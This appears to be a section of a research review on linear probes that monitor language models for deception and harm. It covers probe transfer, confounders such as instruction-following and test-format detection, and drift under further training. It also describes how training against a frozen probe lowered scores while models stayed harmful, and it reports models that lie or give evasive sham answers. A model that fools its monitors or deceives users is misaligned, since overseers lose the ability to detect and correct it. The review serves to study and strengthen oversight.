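There is only weak evidence that training one probe on many kinds of case helps it carry over to new ones. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the single probe that did best on a validation set drawn from three of their data sets, the mean AUROC rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice for any test set. Their mixture was small, though, and they ran no significance tests. FIBS, with about 150 times as many examples, gave much better results, but most of its advantage seems to come from its size, since halving the number of sources barely changed the results when the training set was large.

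A developer could train a probe for each kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds, including bluffs, hoaxes and white lies, and trained a probe on each. They chose the best probe for each data set after seeing the test results, so their mean AUROC of 0.797 overstates what a developer could achieve.

Matching the probe to the kind of deception helps, but not reliably. The probe that did best on one half of a data set also did best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. On artificial test sets for the 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for eight kinds and beat the standard probe for 12.

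The evasion probe scored 0.999 on artificial examples of evasion. This is only limited evidence that it can detect evasive refusals, because many of the other probes also did well on that test set and the model had been instructed to be evasive. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies were also strongly correlated, so the 16 probes probably pick up far fewer distinct signals.

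Separate probes for separate subtypes of harm show the same overlap. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, for subtypes such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They then measured how many independent directions the 55 weight vectors really covered. A singular value decomposition finds these directions and gives each a size σ. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions, m, that accounts for 95 per cent of the total:

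(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

With three probes and sizes of 10, 2 and 1, the first direction would account for 100 / 105, or 95.2 per cent, of the total squared size, so the effective rank would be 1. Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 in every layer but one. The training data may partly explain this, because each probe was trained on just ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary ones. The probes may share a direction that reflects whatever set those ordinary prompts apart.

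The probes had a mean accuracy of 0.90 on held-out prompts from the same sources. Shah and colleagues then combined them by taking the highest of the 55 scores, and tested the combination on harmful requests from another benchmark and harmless mathematics problems. Even with 55 labels, accuracy fell to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5.

The strongest evidence for narrow probes is still *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, whose 18 indicators carried over well to unfamiliar conversations. The indicators break misconduct into parts, so a new kind of misbehaviour may set off some of them. Zhang and colleagues had less success when they adapted this method for their agents. At false positive rates of 2 and 5 per cent, their three probes together caught fewer deceptive runs than the falsification probe alone.

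Every extra probe adds false alarms. If 18 probes each had a false positive rate of 1 per cent and made independent errors, together they would flag 16.5 per cent of harmless cases. To keep the total at 1 per cent, each probe would need a rate of about 0.056 per cent, and a stricter threshold lowers recall. Narrow probes do indicate what kind of problem a reviewer should look for, which a broad probe can't. They make most sense for a developer who knows which misconduct to expect, and Natarajan and colleagues recommend them for that purpose. For misconduct that nobody has foreseen, a large and varied training set seems the better choice.

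### Moving a probe to another model

A new model has its own activations, so a probe's old weights mean nothing there. Retraining needs fresh labels or at least fresh activations for the old examples. Lee and Kondor show that a developer can sometimes avoid relabelling. They trained 11 probes on Qwen-7B and moved them to Mistral-7B, a different company's model, in three steps:

1. Use the probes' weights to compress each Qwen activation to the few coordinates that affect their scores, which are coordinates on the probe-visible quotient.
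2. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models, and fit a linear map that links Mistral's activations to those coordinates.
3. Apply the original probes to the mapped activations.

As a control, they repeated the process with a model whose weights were random. These are the AUROCs on labelled test cases:

| Probe | Qwen-7B | Mistral-7B | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
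| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as new ones trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model. The jailbreaking probe lost most of its signal, although it had been one of the best on Qwen, so how well a probe works on one model doesn't reliably predict how well it will work on another.

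Lee and Kondor also generated eight replies to each prompt and used the transferred probes' scores to choose among them. On Mistral, the share of harmful prompts that got a substantive answer fell from 74 to 58 per cent.

The method also shows where a set of probes has gaps. The developer can calculate how much of the direction for a concept outside the set lies in the space that the existing probes measure. In one test, the share was only 1.4 per cent for privacy violations. A privacy probe transferred through the quotient reached an AUROC of 0.677 on Mistral, compared with 0.929 for one transferred through a map between the complete activations.

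Lee and Kondor consider the lower figure less misleading because it shows the developer that the probes do not cover privacy. They call it a "silent failure" when the complete map transfers a concept well even though the probes do not cover it, and they found this for 24 per cent of 21 concepts. But those transferred probes did work on the test data. Low coverage is therefore best treated as a reason to collect labels and check the probe, since automatically discarding such probes would lose some good monitors. The experiment did not include any deception probes, so it leaves open whether a lie detector could be transferred between companies' models in the same way.

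### Which shifts probes have survived

Probes have kept working when the topic changed but the kind of deception stayed the same. In one model, they also carried over from instructed to spontaneous lies, with some loss of performance. Probes trained on broad data carried over well from chat to instructed sabotage by agents. Some monitors for harmful content have also kept working when applied to another company's model.

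Probes fail most clearly when the kind of lie changes, since the same probe can detect one kind well and do worse than chance on another. A reading that was correct at the start of a conversation can also reverse as the model is drawn into a role. On models trained to have hidden goals, recent probes usually score lies above honest answers but still miss many lies at a strict threshold.

There is the least evidence for the cases that matter most to the proposal. Neither equivocation nor concealment by agents has been properly tested, and agents rarely equivocated in the existing tests. *Did you lie?* did not train its model organisms to evade the detectors, and it says that lies that emerge in some other way may look different inside the model. The studies also mostly change one thing at a time. An agent that hides a goal in its fortieth message, without being told to, combines several changes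 at once, and a probe might miss it even after doing well on each change separately.

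## What a probe can mistake for misalignment

A deception probe trained only on instructed lies could score perfectly by detecting the instruction to lie. It might still score perfectly on new topics and in new languages if every lie in those tests also followed an instruction. Premise 6 is that a probe's score tracks the bad state and not a confounder. A confounder is a feature, such as an instruction, a topic or a layout, that accompanies the bad state and could explain the score.

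Tracking a confounder is a different fault from failing to generalise. A probe can track the target state and still fail on new cases, whereas a probe that tracks a confounder will pass every test in which the confounder and the target state occur together. More data of the same kind won't reveal the problem, so the developer needs cases in which the two occur separately.

A good average score can hide such cases when they are rare. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on Llama-3.3-70B. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses came from prompts with no added instruction to deceive. On those, the AUROC was 0.72 for a detector trained on the model's own responses and 0.53 for one trained on other responses.

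### A probe with two possible meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this problem in a game simple enough to show where the ambiguity comes from. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
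|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe trained on these rows to detect the truth (the secret bit) therefore has the same labels, and gets the same weights, as one trained on them to detect the prescribed answer. The training data doesn't determine which of the two the probe detects.

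The rival cases do distinguish them, and the probe's two AUROCs there must add up to one:

1. The two developers have the same probe, so each rival case has a single score.
2. In every rival case, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit.
3. The AUROC for truth is the share of pairs, each with one bit-1 case and one bit-0 case, in which the bit-1 case scores higher.
4. The AUROC for the prescribed answer uses the same pairs but counts those in which the bit-0 case scores higher.
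5. Every pair counts towards one or the other, and a tie counts half towards each, so the two shares add up to one.

For example, suppose two rival cases with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with bit 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The bit-1 case scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

A truth probe with an AUROC near zero may have been detecting the prescribed answer all along, since the same scores give an AUROC near one when measured against that answer. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

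Jayabahu tested this on models trained with rewards to play the game and on models that a prompt told to deceive rivals. Each question assigned new letters to the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to write. The probes read the final layer just before the answer. These are their AUROCs for truth on rival cases:

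| Model | Probe trained on ally cases | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (average of three runs) | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals the same value every time | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives rivals the same value every time | 0.969 | 1.000 |

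The reward-trained Gemma lied in every rival case that Jayabahu evaluated, yet a weighted sum of its activations still gave the true bit. Training on ally cases doesn't always produce a reversed probe, as the last two rows show. The models in those rows had learned to give every rival the same value, which was false about half the time. You can't tell from the labels alone what a probe will measure.

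In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. New ally probes trained for each wording had AUROCs for truth from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had made the model hide the truth. A single probe, trained with one wording and applied to the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on held-out ally cases, so a developer who had only ally cases could not have told which to trust. On the same rival cases, the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986.

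Keeping one probe can be worse than training a new one. When Jayabahu applied fixed probes to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

The game is much simpler than real deception. The answer is a single letter, and the prompt states the bit, so the successful probes may just be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. They also had 700 training examples, against roughly 350 for the ally probes, and some of the 700 were labelled rival cases, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

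The version where the model works out the bit partly addresses the worry about copying. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21, and a rule for turning the comparison into a bit. In a Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of case performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it was probably not reading a copied token. But no model Jayabahu tested deceived reliably in this version. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model deceiving.

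### Obeying, lying and playing a part

Apollo Research and Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Jayabahu points out that such a probe may detect the instruction instead of a lie, and gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when both instructions are equally common and each case is one in which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie:

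agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

Suppose a model is told to be honest in half of cases and to deceive in the other half. If it never lies when told to be honest and lies 89 per cent of the time when told to deceive, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree in (1 + 0.89) / 2, or 94.5 per cent, of cases. If it always obeys, the labels agree in every case, and no test on such data can show whether a probe detects the instruction or the lie.

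Jayabahu also trained probes on responses that stated no value and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989. So high accuracy on instruction pairs doesn't show that a probe detects lies. However, Apollo's probes also did well in scenarios quite unlike their training data.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested several published probes for confounders of this kind. For their compliance test, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that detects truth should still rank the correct answer higher, whereas a probe that detects obedience should reverse the order.

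They also had models play 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, who make claims that the ordinary assistant would reject. In the easier version of this test, true answers follow an ordinary system prompt and false ones follow the persona's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the harder version, both answers follow the persona's prompt. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

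| Probe | Persona test, different prompts | Persona test, same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Trained on DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The compliance column suggests that the published probes relied heavily on whether the model was following instructions. Only one of them scored above chance on this test, and it ranked answers the wrong way round in the easier persona test.

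Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, so that telling the truth meant disobeying. Its perfect compliance score is therefore unsurprising. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. But there are probably other confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie was nearly perfect on the compliance test and two similar tests, yet scored only 0.171 on personas with the same prompt.

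Confounders can also cause false alarms. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Apollo's probes on harmless cases that look like deception. In some, the user asked for sarcasm or "wrong answers only", and in others the model recited or translated a deceptive line the user had supplied. The probes often had high false positive rates on these cases. A monitor with the same fault would flag ordinary chatbot use by novelists, actors and translators.

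### Detecting the situation instead of the action

A monitor for agents would be most useful if it could warn of a harmful action before the agent took it. Fomin and colleagues tested three methods that might provide such a warning, each on a different family of models, and none worked reliably.

On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version's activations from the original model's, with an AUROC of 1.000. But when it was used as an alarm, its score never crossed the threshold, either in 143 contexts checked just before the model's turn or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response that the experimenters had started. The direction distinguished between two sets of weights, which doesn't help predict what one of them will do next.

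Probes were trained on Llama-3.1-8B at the end of similar unsafe openings to predict whether the model would continue. Probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When probes were trained on one subject area and tested on another, five of the six combinations showed no gain.

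A probe can reach an AUROC of about 0.80 without being able to predict behaviour within a subject area. Suppose half the prompts are about hacking and half about medicine, and the model continues 80 per cent of the hacking prompts and 20 per cent of the medical ones. A probe that detects only the subject gives every hacking prompt the same high score and every medical prompt the same low score, so within each subject it is no better than guessing. But 80 per cent of the prompts the model continues are about hacking, and 80 per cent of those where it stops are about medicine. If each prompt the model continues is paired with each one where it stops, the probe ranks 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of the pairs correctly and ties on another 32 per cent. Ties count half, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

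Fomin and colleagues applied directions for emotions to Gemma-3-27B's activations in a scenario where an agent could blackmail someone. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. However, when two versions of the scene began with the same text, their activations were indistinguishable until the texts diverged, which is unavoidable because a model computes its activations from the text so far. Adding the emotion directions to the activations affected the agent's behaviour, but the effect looked less specific when the researchers compared it with the effect of adding unrelated directions, such as those for cats and weather.

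The same point applies to any probe that reads only the prompt. If a developer runs one prompt 100 times and the model misbehaves in 30 of the runs, the activation at the end of the prompt is the same in all 100. The probe can estimate the prompt's risk, but it can't identify the 30 bad runs. A probe that reads the model's reasoning could in principle identify them, because the runs differ by then. Chan and colleagues' probes read the reasoning, and a stricter test of them would compare several runs of the same request.

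These negative results cover only three methods and only warnings before an action. They are compatible with the sabotage results of Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose probes read the activations after each step, when the action had already occurred.

### The same questions in other words

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) describes another case where a nearly perfect probe failed. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five small models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Linear probes distinguished the two copies' activations with AUROCs of at least 0.9997.

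The probes also worked on exam questions from another benchmark, MMLU, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 for four of the models and 0.913 for the smallest. But when Zolfaghari reworded 106 of the TruthfulQA questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC as much as restructuring the sentences or translating them into another language and back.

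Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the wording of the questions. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the MMLU questions are also worded differently from the training questions. The two tests may have differed in some other way that affected the result. A developer who had tested the probe only on the second benchmark would have trusted it far too much.

A further confounder in the experiment is that fine-tuning itself changes a model in ways a probe can detect. Zolfaghari trained two more copies of each model on random selections of data that did not differ in honesty, and probes could still distinguish the copies with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated them had little in common with the honesty direction (their average cosine similarity was below 0.05), so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole result. But anyone who compares a misaligned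 model with a normal one should also compare two normal models that differ only in their fine-tuning.

### Tests that look like tests

Researchers usually evaluate deception probes on invented scenarios, which raises the possibility that a probe detects that the scenario is a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish tests from real use, then applied it to data sets for studying deception. It classified these shares of the prompts as tests:

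| Data set | Classified as tests |
|---|---|
| Insider trading | 100% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 94% |
| Role-playing | 81% |
| AI Liar (short scenarios with a reason to lie) | 37% |

If a developer trains a probe to distinguish deceptive answers in test scenarios from ordinary chats, the probe could succeed by detecting tests instead of deception. It would then be useless against a model that deceived people in real use. Comparing honest and deceptive answers within the same scenario removes much of this problem, but may not remove all of it, because Nguyen and colleagues found that scripted conversations with deceptive actions tended to look more like tests than honest ones did.

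Their test detector may have been detecting something other than whether a prompt was a test. It scored an AUROC of 0.816 on a set of prompts labelled as testing or deployment, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Noël (2026) later analysed the same set in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* and found that a classifier given only word counts reached 0.993. The test prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so words such as "choices" distinguished the two groups. Unlike the probe, Noël's classifier had the advantage of training on this set's labels, but its score shows that a detector could do well on this set by picking up anything correlated with the prompts' format.

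Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, then rewrote ordinary requests in the style of a benchmark. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as benchmark questions. Making the language more formal without changing the structure had almost no effect.

Devbunova then trained a probe on data in which tests and ordinary requests each came in both formats. The error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2 per cent, and the probe correctly classified every conversational test prompt, all of which the earlier probe had missed. This shows that better training data can stop a probe from relying on format. It is weaker evidence that the new probe detects whether a prompt is a test, because the conversational "tests" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues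 and the probe may have learned to recognise that source.

### Checking what a probe detects

Hewitt and Liang's control task shows whether a probe succeeds by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one random label makes the task trivial and unnatural, because in real text a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

A more serious limitation of control tasks for monitoring is that they can rule out memorising without ruling out a confounder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and on random labels, as a sign that the activations encode the target property. But a probe that detects only the format of a prompt would also have high selectivity if format matched the real labels closely. It would do very well on those labels and badly on random ones, which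 have nothing to do with format.

Noël adapted the idea to directions built from differences of means. Suppose three pairs of prompts give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), which average to (2, 0). Reversing the sign of the second difference changes the average to (⅔, ⅔). Repeating this with random signs produces directions made from the same activations but with no consistent meaning. When Noël applied this method to a published study of test detection, the random-sign directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the real directions' scores. They scored this well partly because the study kept the best score from any layer and counted a reversed ranking as a success, which gave a meaningless direction many chances to do well.

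Matched pairs remove many confounders at once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses the AI Liar data as a test. The honest and deceptive examples in each pair have the same question and answer, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer true or false. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a test-awareness probe similarly built from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic.

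However, the wording that creates the difference within each pair can be a confounder. Noël wrapped the same questions in 36 combinations of phrases indicating a test or real use. Two directions built with the same phrases but different questions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 when the phrases differed. In one family of models, the choice of phrases determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested. Adding questions barely helped, and Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models needs about nine combinations of phrases.

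If the developer suspects a particular confounder, the most direct check is to collect cases where either the confounder or the target is present without the other. Bajwa and Poesio did this for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. In 29 per cent of their non-sycophantic examples, the model agreed with a user who was right, so a probe that had learned to detect agreement would misclassify those examples. The rival cases in Jayabahu's game and the bracket questions of von Klinski and colleagues serve the same purpose.

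Testing a probe on templates held out of training can reveal confounders that nobody has thought of. Many data sets repeat a few sentence patterns with different details, and a random split puts every pattern in both the training set and the test set. When Jayabahu kept whole games and instruction wordings out of training, the AUROC for detecting deceptive instructions fell from at least 0.989 to between 0.66 and 0.95. The stricter split also left fewer training examples, which may explain some of the drop. Results were more encouraging in the version where the model worked out the bit. A probe trained on two of the four templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two in later layers.

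### Prediction without necessity

A developer can also remove a probe's direction from the model's activations to check whether a behaviour depends on it. If it does, the behaviour should become rarer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied this check to responses that went off course, or "derailed". Removing the fitted direction from all 80 layers reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9. Removing a random direction left 19, so the drop was not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

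In other cases, removing a direction that predicts a behaviour doesn't change that behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. The direction for a small Qwen model had a validation score of 0.632, clearly better than chance, but removing it didn't change the model's behaviour. Neither did removing one that scored 0.710, but removing one that scored 0.778 reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to set a general threshold, but they show that a direction can predict a behaviour without being necessary for it.

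A null result is hard to interpret, though, because a model may store the same information more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation that holds a value y twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first entry, removing its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe and the rest of the model can still read y perfectly from the second entry.

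In small models that tracked brackets or the parity of a string of digits, Jiang removed a probe's direction and trained another probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 in one case and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. Jiang then kept removing directions until linear probes could no longer find the information. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their relative accuracy on the task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Someone who tests necessity by removing a single direction can therefore wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use the information.

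Adding a probe's direction to the model's activations is no more conclusive. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression gave the best detectors of deception and high stakes, while differences of means were better at changing the model's behaviour. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. Luikham also found that how well a direction detected deception did not match how well it controlled it. In one of Jayabahu's models, when the bit was 1, adding the ally probe's direction moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals between 16 and 93 per cent. Adding the direction from the better truth probe moved it only between 37 and 52 per cent.

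### Whether a monitor needs a causal direction

A monitor only has to detect misbehaviour, so it can use a signal that plays no part in causing it. For example, a model might represent its last statement as false only after making it. Removing that representation wouldn't have prevented the lie, but a monitor could still use it to flag the lie. Gupta and colleagues accept that a feature can be useful for detection even if an attempt to steer the model with it fails. Such a failure does weaken any claim that the feature causes the behaviour.

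A direction can play a causal role in deception and still be a poor detector of it. A model may need to represent what a person believes in order to deceive them, but it needs the same representation to correct a student's mistake. A probe for that representation might catch every deception but raise too many false alarms to be useful.

Causal evidence is valuable mainly because no list of confounders is complete. If a model can't deceive without a certain signal, a monitor that reads the signal should still work in untested situations. If the signal only tends to accompany deception, the developer has to assume that it will continue to do so. That may be acceptable for a probe that selects stored conversations for review, since a reviewer can notice when the flagged conversations share only a topic or format. Relying on such a probe to stop an agent is much riskier, because a missed deception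 doesn't alert anyone that the signal has stopped accompanying deception.

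## What happens to a probe when the model is trained further

The proposal's last premise is that a probe still works after developers train the model further. This training changes the model's activations, but a frozen probe keeps the weights it learned on the old version.

The effect of further training on a probe depends largely on whether the training uses the probe. Training that doesn't use it may still move the model's activations away from those the probe was trained on, but it doesn't push the model towards a good score. If the developer rewards a good score, training can improve the score either by improving the model's behaviour or by changing the activations the probe reads without improving its behaviour.

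### Drift in training that ignores the probe

Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 2 units along the first entry of an activation, and a probe has weights (1, 0). Further training rotates this difference by 30 degrees, from (2, 0) to (1.73, 1). The frozen probe now measures a gap of 1.73, 87 per cent of the full difference. If both classes form round clouds of equal width, this would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. After a 90-degree rotation, the probe would measure no gap.

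*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured this effect for probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which had only learned to continue text, and applied them unchanged to two further-trained versions of each. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model, distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

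The direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those in the training data, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate benchmark. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 82 to 86 per cent expected from the angles, probably because part of the rotation was in directions the probes ignore. The size of the angle didn't predict the change in AUROC, so after an update a developer should test the probe on labelled cases instead of measuring how far the activations have moved.

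The threshold transferred less well. On the base models, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, while the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models.

Other studies found much worse drift. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers repaired them without new labels by pairing activations from before and after the extra training and fitting a linear map with a shift between the two sets. This restored the probes in all nine cases, whereas rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. The full method resembles Lee and Kondor's way of moving probes between companies' models and has a similar limit, because the map can restore access only to information that the model still represents.

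Jayabahu cites a result on deception probes from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training never used the probe, but the mean AUROC outside the probe's training domain fell to 0.376 across four models, with a standard deviation of 0.261. A mean below 0.5 suggests that some probes had started to rank honest answers above deceptive ones, though the ambiguous labels that Jayabahu studied could also produce such a score.

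Tsatsos didn't test models trained only by reinforcement learning, because the available ones had barely changed from their base models. The two results therefore don't conflict, but the fact that a probe for harmful requests still worked after distillation doesn't mean that a deception probe will still work after reinforcement learning.

### When the score becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With a frozen probe, this can happen when training moves activations across the probe's fixed boundary. Suppose a probe flags weighted sums above 0. Two harmful answers score 2 and 1, and two harmless ones score −1 and −2. If training moves every activation three units in the harmless direction, the harmful answers score −1 and −2 and the harmless ones −4 and −5. The probe now flags nothing, although the model still gives the same answers.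 Lowering the threshold to −3 would fix the monitor, just as a lower threshold would for the lies whose scores all fell in a new setting. But a developer who saw only that the alarms had stopped might think the model had improved.

In general, training can produce a model that behaves badly while a probe reads low.

### Training against frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a study from September 2026, tested whether such training could still improve behaviour. The harmfulness experiments used two models that complied with harmful requests: an abliterated copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct, which had never learned to refuse. The honesty experiments used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

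At each step, the model answered 16 prompts, half of them intended to draw out the bad behaviour, and the probe scored the tokens of its answers. The researchers then adjusted the model to reduce this loss:

total loss = probe loss + β × penalty for leaving the base model

With a single probe, the probe loss is the average of max(0, 1 + z) over all tokens, where z is the probe's weighted sum including its constant. The four scores in the example above (2, 1, −1 and −2) give 3, 2, 0 and 0, an average of 1.25. After the shift, all four give 0, so the loss reaches its minimum even though the answers haven't changed.

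The penalty compares how the original and trained models predict the next token on ordinary, harmless exchanges:

penalty = sum over tokens of p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

The penalty discourages the model from lowering its probe score in ways that damage its ordinary answers. Suppose the original model gives each of two tokens a probability of 50 per cent. The penalty is 0.02 if the trained model gives them 60 and 40 per cent, and 0.51 if it gives them 90 and 10 per cent. The weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

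In some runs the probe stayed frozen. In others, the researchers refitted it after every step, by running the same labelled texts through the changed model and updating the probe's weights. They tested single linear probes and groups of 16 non-linear probes in which any one could flag a token. A language model then judged the answers to 40 new harmful requests, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1:

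| Probes used in training | Mistral 7B | Abliterated Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, refitted | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear probes, refitted | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusal training intact, scored 0.09. The scores are rather noisy. The Llama model trained with the refitted linear probe scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.35 in another on the same 40 requests.

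With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models remained harmful. The average scores of harmful and harmless texts both fell until the harmful average crossed the boundary. Refitting the probes prevented this crossing because the boundary moved with the activations. By the end, some refitted probes had rotated about 90 degrees from their starting direction.

For the table, the researchers selected versions of the models that kept at least 95 per cent of their average score on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Scores on individual tests could still fall by more than 5 per cent. With the refitted linear probe, Llama's score for following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

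The researchers measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, which test whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Qwen's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one refitted linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear probes, with little or no loss of utility. When a user demanded an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained version said that the dinosaur was real.

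These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best version of each model. Smith and colleagues' doubts about MASK also apply. If a model treats some of the scenarios as fiction, part of the improvement may be less role-playing.

### Alignment or avoidance

When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the abliterated Llama complied. After training with a refitted probe, it explained that a "bomb" in cooking is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

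This result is safe, but it isn't what developers ordinarily mean by alignment. The model doesn't decline or say why, so a user with a legitimate question about explosives would learn nothing from the reply. Whether the reply is also deceptive depends on whether the model believes the user wanted dinner. The probe loss penalises certain activations but doesn't define a good answer, so training can produce any kind of answer that scores low, including the garbled text and fake compliance described earlier.

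Some evidence suggests that the change went beyond a learned habit of refusing. Removing the refusal direction from the ordinary Llama raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but raised the scores of models trained with continuously refitted probes by at most 0.07.

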